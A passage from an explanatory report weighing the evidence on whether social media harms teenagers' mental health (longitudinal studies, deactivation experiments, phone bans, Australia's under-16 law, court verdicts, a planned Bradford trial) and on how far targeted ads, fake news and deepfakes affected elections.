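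h(1 − h)d² ÷ p(1 − p) = (0.04 × 0.96 × 0.10²) ÷ (0.104 × 0.896) ≈ 0.004

The result is only 0.4 percent because heavy use is rare and 96 of the 104 depressed girls are not heavy users. Knowing a girl's screen time therefore hardly helps in guessing whether she is depressed.

If heavy use causes the whole difference, a parent has good reason to worry about a daughter who is one of the 40 heavy users. But heavy use would account for only four of the 104 cases, because the other four depressed heavy users would have been depressed anyway. The same numbers can therefore justify both concern about safety and doubt about whether social media caused a national rise in depression.

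In a British survey of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds, one of the three sources that Orben and Przybylski used, about a quarter of girls and a tenth of boys spent at least five hours a day on social media. Kelly, Zilanawala and colleagues (2019) found in *Social Media Use and Adolescent Mental Health* that these girls had depressive symptom scores 50 percent higher than girls who used it for one to three hours. The difference for boys was 35 percent. *Depression links with social media twice as high among girls*, a summary from ISER at the University of Essex, reports that 12 percent of light users and 38 percent of heavy users had clinically relevant symptoms.

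The ratio of those two percentages is about 3.2, but Haidt and Rausch calculate 2.65 for girls alone. Pooling boys and girls can exaggerate a link as well as hide one, and it probably explains part of the difference here, because girls both use social media more and report more depression.

Each side also chooses comparisons that suit it. Comparing the association with that for eating potatoes makes it sound silly. Haidt and Rausch compare their ratio of 2.65 with the 2.45 for girls who sleep less than seven hours. In a review described in *Social Media Poses Risks to Children's Mental Health, Review Concludes* (Thompson, 2026), Samantha Teague and colleagues compare the risk with that from physical inactivity and an unhealthy diet.

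None of these comparisons shows that social media causes depression. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health* uses a survey of 8,466 pupils in Bradford, England, to predict how many fewer would have clinical-level symptoms under various daily time limits. That prediction can be right only if time spent on social media causes the symptoms.

### Which comes first

Odgers argued in a 2024 *Nature* review of Haidt's book that the link mostly runs from poor mental health to social media use, because young people who are already struggling use social media more, or differently. This is plausible. Fassi and colleagues compared adolescents with and without mental health conditions and, according to the National Elf Service's summary, found that those with conditions use social media differently.

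Longitudinal studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can show which change tends to come first. Odgers cited studies led by Puukko, Heffer and Hancock. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* disputes her reading of those studies. It adds studies by Riehm and colleagues, Grund and Luciana, and Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, 2025).

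| Study | Participants | Did use predict later symptoms? | Did symptoms predict later use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puukko and colleagues | 2,891 Finnish adolescents | No | Yes, slightly |
| Heffer and colleagues | 597 Canadian pupils | Not for girls; borderline for boys | For girls only |
| Hancock and colleagues | 24 earlier studies, pooled | No | No |
| Riehm and colleagues | 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 | Yes | Not tested |
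| Nagata and colleagues | 11,876 American children | Yes | No |
| Grund and Luciana | The same American cohort | Not tested | No |

The studies Odgers cited give her claim only limited support. Puukko and colleagues asked how often teenagers chatted, posted and followed friends, not how many hours they spent. Hancock and colleagues found no link in either direction. After Babel also overstates its case. It concludes that all three of its additional studies found that earlier use predicted later depression, although by its own account Grund and Luciana tested only whether earlier depression predicted later use.

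Nagata and colleagues compared each child with that child's own average, which removes lasting differences between children, such as temperament or family income. When children used social media more than was usual for them, their depressive symptoms were slightly higher a year later, by roughly 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations (SD) for each SD increase in use. This design cannot rule out events during the study, such as parents separating, that could increase both social media use and depression.

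Newer results also conflict. Qiqi Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that time on social media did not predict teenagers' later mental health problems, as MediaCat reported. Haidt and Rausch acknowledge the study in a note and say they have asked for its data.

Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne with yearly surveys. They adjusted for earlier depression, bullying, sleep, parental support and previous social media use. Adolescents who used social media for more than two hours a day had 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 a year later than those who used it for less than one hour (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). Among girls aged 12 and 13 the difference was 10.8, with a wider interval of 2.7 to 18.9. The study found no clear pattern for self-harm. Nearly four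 fifths of participants had missed at least one answer the analysis needed, so the researchers estimated many values.

Across all ages, the difference was almost the same for boys (5.8 per 100) as for girls (6.7). *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* describes another cohort, in which the link with depression was stronger for girls but the link with anxiety was not. The claim that the harm falls mainly on girls is therefore less certain than the 2022 reanalysis suggests.

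### What the experts agreed on

In 2025, Capraro and colleagues surveyed researchers to find out where they agree. The survey covered 26 claims taken from *The Anxious Generation*. Haidt and Rausch helped to draft the claims but did not analyze the answers. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts rate statements, the organizers revise them in response to criticism, and the experts rate them again.

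In the first round, more experts rated each claim "probably true" than "probably false", and a majority chose "probably true" for 23 of the 26 claims. In the later rounds, experts instead judged whether summaries of the evidence were accurate. Agreement was usually above 90 percent, but many of the summaries described the evidence as weak. For example, 97 percent endorsed a statement that the evidence does not establish that heavy use damages attention.

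People can therefore quote the survey in support of two different messages. Haidt's newsletter announced it under the headline *New Study Finds Most Experts Share Concerns About the Effects of Smartphones*, and Haidt and Rausch cite it for "strong agreement" that 25 of the 26 claims were probably true. A reader commenting in After Babel objected that they were relying on the first round, which took place before the panel had reviewed the evidence. The reader quoted the lead author, Valerio Capraro, as saying that the panel had found causal evidence only for sleep problems. Another version of the paper, *A collective review on some potential negative impacts*, does not use the word "consensus" in its title and reports that the experts judged the evidence for most other claims insufficient.

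Even the argument about sleep is incomplete. The experts agreed that heavy use can cause some sleep problems and that chronic sleep deprivation can damage mental health, but they also agreed that it is unclear how far phone use causes sleep deprivation. None of the 26 claims was that phones or social media caused the rise in mental illness, so the survey did not directly measure opinion on that question.

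The panel was also not a random sample, since the organizers recruited experts through nominations and referrals. They found some evidence that the more critical experts were more likely to drop out. At the start, though, two thirds of the experts thought the effect of phones and social media depended on the circumstances, while 26 percent thought it was negative and 4 percent thought it was positive.

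### The 2026 quarrel over children's memory

In March 2026 a similar argument began over thinking skills, which City Journal covered in *Social Media Hurts Kids' Brains. Or Maybe Not?* (2026). A study in *The Lancet Regional Health* had divided American children into three groups by how their social media use changed from about age nine. More than half used very little throughout, about 40 percent increased to nearly an hour a day by age 12, and 6 percent reached more than three hours. The study adjusted for the children's earlier test scores and other differences, and found that the heaviest users did worse than the lightest on all four cognitive tests, mostly by between 0.1 and 0.25 standard deviations.

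Jordan Lasker, who blogs as Crémieux, reanalyzed the data almost at once. He compared siblings, who share a home, and compared the same children at different ages. Most of his results were not statistically significant, but two of the same-child comparisons still pointed to harm. Lasker suggested that these two results might reflect changes affecting whole families, since the sibling comparison did not show the same effect.

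Lasker's reanalysis makes the original finding less certain but does not refute it. His sibling comparisons remove differences between families that the original study could only adjust for. But his estimates are for one hour of use, while the original study compared groups that differed by several hours. An effect of 0.05 SD per hour would look small beside a gap of 0.15 SD, but it amounts to the same gap for a child with three extra hours a day. Comparing siblings also discards much of the information in a survey, which makes a small effect easier to miss.

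### What each side can defend

Haidt and Rausch write that countries ran "a giant uncontrolled experiment on their own children" and that it harmed the children. The psychologist Chris Ferguson, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to two studies and a perspective piece*, says researchers should stop thinking of social media or smartphones as directly related to teenage mental health. The observational evidence supports neither statement. Studies have repeatedly linked heavy use to depression, which is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's view, but Haidt and Rausch treat a possible cause as an established one.

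Critics can defend the narrower position that the average association is small and its direction is still disputed. Haidt and his supporters can defend the claim that heavy users, particularly in early adolescence, are more likely to become depressed, and that social media may be part of the reason.

The Melbourne results allow a rough estimate of the possible effect on a whole population. By age 17 or 18, about half of the girls in that study used social media for more than two hours a day, and 40 to 50 percent reported high depressive symptoms at 18. If social media caused all of the 6.7 extra cases per 100 girls, cutting all the heavier users to under an hour a day would lower the share with high symptoms by about three percentage points. That would be worthwhile, but most of the depression would remain. Social media probably could not have caused most of the rise since 2012 unless it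 harmed whole groups of friends at once, including those who use it little, and comparing heavy users with light ones cannot detect that.

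## What experiments and bans on teenage social media use have found

Surveys have not settled whether social media makes teenagers depressed, largely because teenagers choose how much to use it. Experiments avoid this problem by paying randomly chosen people to quit, and new laws that restrict phones or accounts for whole age groups offer another test. But so far, the best experiments have studied adults, and the laws that cover teenagers have not changed their habits much.

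### What happens when adults quit

The earliest evidence comes from a natural experiment, Facebook's opening to one American college after another in 2004 and 2005. The economist Luca Braghieri and two colleagues compared students at colleges that already had Facebook with students at colleges that did not, and concluded in a 2022 paper that its arrival had worsened students' mental health. Because whole campuses gained access together, the comparison can pick up effects that spread between friends, which an experiment on scattered individuals would miss. But Facebook had no news feed at the time, as Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, so a feed algorithm could not have harmed those students.

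For a later study, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money they would want to give up Facebook for four weeks. About 1,700 people said they would accept less than $102. The researchers randomly chose some of them to be paid for quitting, and the rest used Facebook as usual. More than 90 percent of those chosen stayed off Facebook, and less than 2 percent of the sample failed to complete the final survey.

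The much larger experiments of 2020 were part of the Meta election project. Allcott and colleagues paid some users to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election and paid the rest to deactivate for only the first week. Since both groups were paid to deactivate, people in the six-week group had less reason to report feeling better just because they thought the researchers expected it.

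| Experiment | Participants | Extra time off, compared with the control group | Improvement in well-being (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | About 1,700 | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 5 weeks | 0.06 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 5 weeks | 0.04 |

An improvement of 0.06 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 52nd. The Instagram result is the least certain, because it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes. The 2020 figures may be slightly too low. The final survey asked how people had felt over the past four weeks, but it stayed open for two weeks after Meta restored the accounts, so the last people to answer were partly describing how they felt after returning to the platform.

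Both teams also analyzed their data as if they had run only a survey. The 2018 estimates were far larger than the experimental effect, and the 2020 estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions. This is a reason to distrust the correlations on both sides of the dispute over teenage social media use.

Quitting one app does not necessarily mean spending less time on a phone. People who left Facebook in 2018 gained about an hour a day and reported spending more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. But when the researchers tracked phones in 2020, they found that people who gave up Instagram used other apps for all the time they saved. The Instagram experiment therefore compared Instagram with other apps, and it hardly tested Haidt's argument that phones harm people by taking time away from friends and sleep.

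Combining the experiments has not ended the disagreement. Chris Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis, which statistically averaged their results, found an effect close to zero. Haidt and Rausch reanalyzed the studies and objected that Ferguson had mixed very short breaks with longer ones, which they think do bring benefits. The objection is reasonable, since people who have been off an app for a day may miss it. But the two largest experiments lasted four and six weeks and still found improvements of less than 0.1 SD.

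### Why the missing teenagers matter

None of the 35,442 people in the 2020 experiments was under 18. Haidt's claim is mainly about girls around puberty, and the average effect on adults could overstate or understate the effect on them. The closest evidence is that women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect. This fits Haidt's account, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the result could be due to chance. In the Facebook experiment, people over 35 benefited most.

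Amy Orben says in the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* that she knows of no high-quality study that has removed or greatly reduced healthy under-eighteens' social media use and examined the effects. The claim that cutting back would improve ordinary teenagers' mental health is therefore untested.

The adult experiments are even less informative about why teenage mental health declined. By one measure that Allcott and colleagues cite, young people's emotional state worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, about nine times the effect of quitting Instagram. However, five weeks off a platform cannot undo years of use. The participants also quit while their friends stayed, so the experiments would miss the cohort effect that Haidt describes.

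### School phone bans

School smartphone bans cover whole groups of friends, but only for part of the day. Twenty-one American states enforced one in the fall of 2025. In *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans*, Saffer (2026) used an annual national survey of about 11,500 teenagers aged 14 to 17 to compare states that had bans with a weighted combination of other states that had followed similar trends before the bans. He found no evidence that the bans improved mental health.

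Saffer calls the result preliminary because the data end in 2025 and cover at most a few months of most of the bans. An earlier version of the study, which he described in ProMarket, had post-ban data for only three states. Its measures were also a poor match for the claim that phones cause depression. They included whether children did their homework, showed curiosity and cared about doing well in school.

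Bans may also remove too little phone use to matter. The earlier version found no sign that bans reduced total screen time. The newer one found that teenagers did not use their phones more after school to compensate, which suggests that the bans had removed little phone use.

Another study that Saffer summarizes in ProMarket examined schools that required pupils to lock their phones in pouches. Phone use at school fell substantially. Pupils' well-being at school declined in the first year and improved in later years, while test scores did not change. If state bans follow the same course, a benefit is least likely to appear in the first months, and later data could show an improvement where Saffer found no effect. However, the pouch study did not measure how pupils felt outside school, so it cannot show whether their mental health improved overall.

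### Australia's under-16 law

Australia went further than school bans. Since December 10, 2025, its law has required social media platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Companies risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. The law still allows children to view social media. Geraghty and Goldstein (2026) note in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* that even if the law worked perfectly, a 14-year-old could still watch YouTube without an account.

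For *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (2026), Barnes, Hall and colleagues surveyed 436 adolescents before the law took effect and 408 of them again about three months later. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms, most of them through their own accounts. About a third of these users had not encountered any age check. The most common check only required them to state their age.

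To estimate the law's effect, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below a cutoff with people just above it. A teenager who is 15 years and 10 months old differs little from one who is 16 years and 2 months old, except that the law applies only to the first. If the law reduced social media use, use should jump at age 16.

Barnes and colleagues found no such jump, but their study could not have detected a modest one. The analysis of daily use included only 49 teenagers below the age limit and 38 above it. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a decrease of 92 percentage points to an increase of 83, so the data were compatible with almost any effect. The researchers had planned the study to detect a difference as large as 90 percent daily use on one side of the limit and 45 percent on the other. The design also tests the law near the age limit,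 where it is probably weakest, because a company that estimates age from a selfie will struggle to tell a boy of nearly 16 from one who has just turned 16.

The simpler figures are a little more encouraging for the law. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among those aged 14 and 15 but rose from 80 to 89 percent among those aged 16 and over, so the gap between the two groups grew from 2 percentage points to 20. Daily use barely changed among those aged 12 and 13. Barnes and colleagues present these numbers only as description, and the oldest group had just 100 members, so the widening gap is a reason to keep measuring but not yet evidence that the law worked.

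Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, is running a larger evaluation with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports the first results, from 803 children aged 10 to 15 surveyed shortly before the law took effect and again three months after.

| Measure | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
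| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Said that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Children who still had an account most often said this was because the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Children used messaging apps and online games more often than before. Most reported little or no change in their well-being, and 65.4 percent said the law had made no difference to them.

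The fall in the share of children who think everyone their age is on social media may prove more important than the small fall in use. Haidt argues that children find it hard to quit on their own because their friends stay, so a law that works should first make being off social media seem normal. But these findings come from a before-and-after comparison, with no group of similar children outside the law. Publicity about the law could also have changed what children were willing to tell a government survey.

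eSafety scheduled further surveys for June and July 2026 and for the end of the year, with the last one due in late 2027. Barnes and colleagues planned their next round for December 2026.

### Why a weak ban cannot test for harm

Australia's law changed teenagers' social media use too little for their unchanged well-being to be a sign that social media does little damage. A ban's average effect across all children is roughly the share who stop using social media multiplied by the effect on each child who stops.

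Suppose that quitting improves a child's well-being by 0.2 SD, more than twice the largest effect in the adult experiments. The share of children using restricted platforms fell by 4.4 percentage points. If the law caused all of that fall, the average improvement across all children would be:

0.044 × 0.2 SD ≈ 0.009 SD

Researchers would need about 200,000 children in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. Including the effect on children who cut down without quitting would increase the average, but not enough to detect it among 803 children. The survey's results would have been much the same whether social media was harmless or seriously harmful.

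By the same arithmetic, if Australian children had become much happier in those three months, the small fall in use could hardly have been the reason.

The early figures show that the law did not quickly get most under-16s off the restricted platforms. eSafety blames the companies' age checks, and stricter enforcement could still change use enough for studies to detect an effect on mental health.

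### The British pilots

The British government tested social media restrictions with individual families. In May 2026, one group limited each app to 15 minutes a day, another stayed off social media from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., a third deleted the apps, and a control group changed nothing. DSIT's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), a study for the UK's technology ministry, draws on 309 initial interviews with teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents, and a second round after a month of restrictions.

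Teenagers in all three restricted groups said they slept better, concentrated more easily and spent more time with their families. Families found the night curfew easiest to manage, and many kept it afterwards. Deleting the apps seemed to help concentration most, but it also cut teenagers off from the group chats where their friends made plans. Many teenagers were irritable at first and calmer after about a week, which supports Haidt and Rausch's doubts about very short experiments.

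None of this shows that the restrictions caused the improvements, as DSIT acknowledges. The groups reflected families' preferences, and some participants switched to a restriction they found easier. Everyone knew what the study was about, and the month included a school holiday with good weather. Many teenagers also got around the limits by using laptops or old phones.

The loneliness is also hard to interpret, because these teenagers left group chats that their friends were still using. That would happen less under a national ban that covered everyone, so the pilots may exaggerate its social cost. The prime minister announced a ban on June 15, a month before the ministry published the study.

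### Project Mercury

*Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports on a filing by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta. According to the filing, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The lawyers allege that Meta then stopped the research and internally dismissed the results as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that staying silent would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

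Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes". The underlying documents were not public when the filing appeared, so outsiders could not check how many people took part, how large the effect was or who had dropped out.

The concern about method has some basis. People who have read for years that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better when they quit because they expect to, and a week is a short time. The 2020 election experiments reduced the effect of expectations by having the control group deactivate too. A flaw in one study is a weak reason to abandon the question, and Meta could have repeated Project Mercury with a similar design.

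Even if the filing is accurate, Project Mercury adds little to what is known about the size of the harm. Its result points in the same direction as the published experiments, including those that academics ran with Meta in the same year. The filing's description also does not suggest that the study focused on teenagers. The allegation matters more as evidence about Meta's conduct, because the lawyers also say that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

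### What the 2026 verdicts establish

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent for designing platforms that harm young people (Reuters, *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids*, 2026). The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley G.M., had used social media compulsively as a small child and blamed it for her depression and anxiety. The jury awarded her $6 million, with $4.2 million to come from Meta and $1.8 million from Google. Half of the award was compensation and half was punitive damages (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026).

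Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jurors had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. A substantial factor need not be the only cause or even the main one. Jurors in a civil case also need only find a claim more likely true than not, a lower standard than scientists usually apply.

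The verdict makes the two companies legally responsible for harm to this woman, unless a higher court overturns it, but it does not show how many other users have suffered similar harm. A jury could rightly award damages to a badly injured user even if the product harmed only one user in 10,000. A single case also cannot show why depression rose across a country, because the jury did not have to compare 2010 with 2020 or social media with other causes.

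Studies of averages have the opposite limitation, because a small average effect can hide serious harm to a few people. An average improvement of 0.04 SD among Instagram users therefore does not contradict Kaley G.M.'s account. The case is a test for thousands of similar lawsuits in California, whose outcomes will depend on each plaintiff's history as well as on general research.

A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case the day before, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*. Neither award measures how strong the evidence is that social media causes depression.

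### The trial in Bradford

The IRL ("in real life") Trial should provide the experiment on teenagers that the debate has lacked. Orben and Dan Lewer, a public health researcher, lead it in Bradford, England. They plan to recruit about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 from at least ten schools and randomly assign whole year groups to one of two versions of a phone app. One version limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., while the other only records use. The restrictions last six weeks and cover TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, YouTube and several other platforms, but not WhatsApp.

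According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), the main outcome is anxiety, which pupils report in a questionnaire before and after. The researchers will also measure depression, well-being, sleep and bullying.

Assigning whole year groups deals with the loneliness problem in the British pilots, because most of a pupil's classmates will face the same limit. It also tests part of Haidt's argument that children benefit most when their friends cut back too.

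| Possible result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Use falls and anxiety falls | Limiting social media reduces anxiety in ordinary teenagers within weeks |
| Use falls and anxiety stays the same | Six weeks of limits bring no large benefit, though a small or slow one remains possible |
| Use barely falls and anxiety stays the same | The limits failed, and the effect of using social media less is still untested |
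| Use falls and anxiety rises | For these pupils, losing contact or entertainment outweighs any benefit |

The app records only the phone it is installed on, so if pupils switch to a tablet or an old phone, the trial could appear to have the second result when it actually has the third. If anxiety falls, the trial cannot show whether the daily limit or the night curfew was responsible, because the same pupils get both. Pupils will also know whether the app is restricting them, which could influence their answers.

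A null result would need careful interpretation, because the Bradford trial could easily miss an effect in teenagers as small as the 0.04 to 0.09 SD found in the adult experiments. Pupils in the same year group share teachers, friends and exams, so 4,000 of them provide less information than 4,000 unconnected teenagers. If the trial has 32 year groups and just 1 percent of the variation in anxiety is between year groups, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is about 0.13 SD. Adjusting for each pupil's initial anxiety would allow it to detect somewhat smaller differences.

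The Bradford trial cannot settle why teenage mental health declined after 2012. Its pupils have grown up with smartphones, and six weeks of limits will not recreate the childhood that Haidt says phones replaced. A clear benefit would make his explanation more plausible and would be strong evidence on the separate question of whether ordinary use is safe.

The researchers planned to enroll pupils from September 7, 2026, until the end of March 2027. They expect to finish the analysis by mid-summer 2027.

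## Targeted political ads, fake news and election deepfakes

After Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump in 2016, many commentators concluded that online manipulation could decide elections. They blamed false news stories, some spread by Russian accounts, and ads matched to each voter's personality. By 2024 the main worry was deepfakes, meaning AI-made images, recordings and videos of things that never happened.

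Targeted political ads, fake news and election deepfakes all existed, but they could decide an election only if enough voters saw them and they changed how those people voted or whether they voted. Evidence that such material was produced is much easier to find than evidence that voters saw it or that it affected their voting.

### What Cambridge Analytica had

Psychographic targeting means choosing ads for people according to their predicted personalities. An anxious voter might see an ad about burglaries, while an outgoing one might see an ad about a rally. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica became famous for it after obtaining Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 people used Kogan's app, which included a personality quiz and collected data on their friends. Facebook estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million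 people in total. Kogan predicted personality traits from what people had "liked", and Cambridge Analytica received data on about 30 million American voters.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office or ICO (2020), spent three years on the case and tried to reconstruct the company's methods from 42 computers and 31 servers. The company's marketing had promised more than 5,000 "data points" on each of 230 million American adults. Investigators found a partial list of what it held in September 2015, including these sets:

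| Data | Data points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | About 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | About 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
| Personality inventories | 10 | 30 million |

Someone in all five sets would have had about 4,130 data points, and at most 30 million people could have been in all five. The company may have held more than the list shows, but the ICO thought the marketing claim was probably exaggerated.

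The company used ordinary methods and relied mainly on free, widely used machine learning software. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that employees doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public. The ICO suspected that the data had informed advertising in the 2016 presidential race, but could not link Kogan's data to any specific part of a campaign. It also concluded that Brexit campaigners could not have used the data Kogan had passed on, because it was about American voters.

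Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that other news outlets had misreported the ICO's letter as clearing everyone involved. The objection is fair, since the letter listed a £500,000 penalty that Facebook had paid and a seven-year ban on Cambridge Analytica's Alexander Nix serving as a company director. But a company can misuse personal data without persuading anyone. The ICO was answering a parliamentary committee's questions about data protection and did not try to measure the effect on votes.

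### Whether matching ads to people works

The best-known evidence for psychographic targeting comes from consumer advertising. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Sandra Matz and colleagues showed Facebook ads to more than 3.5 million people. Ads that matched a person's extraversion or openness to experience drew up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. Dean Eckles and two colleagues replied that Facebook's software helps choose who sees each ad, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even if the gains are real, they may not carry over to politics, because few people are as loyal to a cosmetics brand as committed Democrats or Republicans are to their party.

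In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues worked out which policy ads were most persuasive to which kinds of people, then compared targeted ads with simpler strategies. When all the ads concerned the same policy, targeting was at least 70 percent more persuasive on average, though mainly for one of the two policies tested. Choosing ads by more than one personal characteristic did not detectably increase the gain. If knowing one fact about a voter works as well as knowing several, a database with thousands of facts is much less useful than Cambridge Analytica suggested. A 70 percent increase in a small effect is also still small. If a generic ad changes one mind in 100, a targeted one would change 1.7.

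In a survey experiment, researchers show people the ad, but a campaign has to reach people who might change sides. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) examined how often campaigns reached such people and what effect the ads had. As part of Meta's 2020 election project, the researchers removed all political ads from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the vote. The experiment included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Another group on Facebook lost only the ads that campaigns had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters.

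Users who kept political ads saw an average of 23 a week on Facebook. But campaigns mostly advertised to their own side, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. About 46 percent of the presidential ads asked for donations, while 26 percent were meant to persuade.

Removing political ads had no detectable effect on what people knew, how polarized they were, whether they voted or whom they supported. Allcott and colleagues could rule out effects above 0.043 standard deviations (SD) on political knowledge, polarization and belief that the election was legitimate, and above 0.024 SD on opinions of Trump. People who lost only the targeted ads voted slightly more for Trump, but that result was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, and it did not appear among people who lost all political ads.

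The estimate for votes is less precise. The ads gained a party about two net votes (votes for its candidate minus votes for the opponent) per 100 of its own supporters who saw them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.2. Since both parties advertised to their supporters, any gains would have partly canceled out. But Joe Biden won Georgia by about a quarter of a percentage point, and an effect far too small for this experiment to detect could decide a race that close.

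Campaigns may be right to buy Facebook ads even though the ads leave public opinion almost unchanged, because even a tiny effect can justify the expense. The results are compatible with up to 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, while an earlier study of television ads found about six. The experiment refutes the claim that political ads on Facebook substantially changed users' opinions in the last weeks of the 2020 race. Ads may change opinions more earlier in a campaign, or in elections where voters know less about the candidates.

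### Fake news reached a few people many times

Exposure to fake news in 2016 was very uneven, and few people shared it. For *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2019), Nir Grinberg and colleagues matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of exposure to fake news. In *Less than you think* (2019), Andrew Guess and two colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the Facebook users they studied had shared no links to fake news sites. Users over 65 shared nearly seven times as many such links as the youngest group.

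Russian propaganda reached a similarly narrow audience. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran accounts that posed as Americans. Gregory Eady and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and checked which of the agency's posts could have appeared in their feeds. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), they report that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposures, and that strong Republicans saw the most. Posts from news organizations and politicians were far more common in users' feeds. Exposure to the Russian accounts had no meaningful relationship with changes in people's attitudes or voting.

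The study was not a randomized experiment, and its sample may have been too small to detect a small effect. It also covered only fake accounts' posts, which were one part of the Russian effort. Russian hackers stole Democrats' emails, which reached the public largely through ordinary news coverage, and the study did not measure the effect of that coverage.

Ceren Budak and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024). They concluded that public debate had exaggerated how much false content the average person sees, how far algorithms are responsible for that exposure, and how much social media causes wider problems such as polarization. They still want companies to be held accountable for the false content that reaches the small minority who see a lot of it, and they want more research outside the United States and Western Europe.

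That minority can still matter, as with the small audience for extremist videos on YouTube. One percent of 150 million voters is 1.5 million people, and a few thousand are enough to storm a parliament. Most of these people may have held extreme views before they saw any fake news, but repeated exposure could still influence how they act on them, which none of these exposure studies tested.

False stories can also reach the public through politicians. In a televised debate in 2024, Trump said that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Tens of millions of viewers heard the claim without visiting a fake news site, so a study of links to such sites would not have counted them.

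In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. Nobody had established that the campaign changed votes or measured how many it had won.

### What AI added in 2024

Many experts expected far worse in 2024. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says that year was supposed to be the "first AI election", with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud flooding voters. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and warned that AI was making it worse.

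Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that this would not happen, and they checked the outcome in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They examined every case in a database WIRED compiled from elections around the world. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody had intended to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

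The News Literacy Project tracked false claims about the American election and found that "cheap fakes" made with older methods, such as slowed-down or misleadingly edited videos, were seven times as common as AI-generated items. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during the British election and 11 during the French and European Parliament elections combined. It found no sign that they had changed a result.

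The most notorious American case was a phone call in January 2024 that used a clone of Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. According to PolitiFact, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes at a cost of $1, and the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message.

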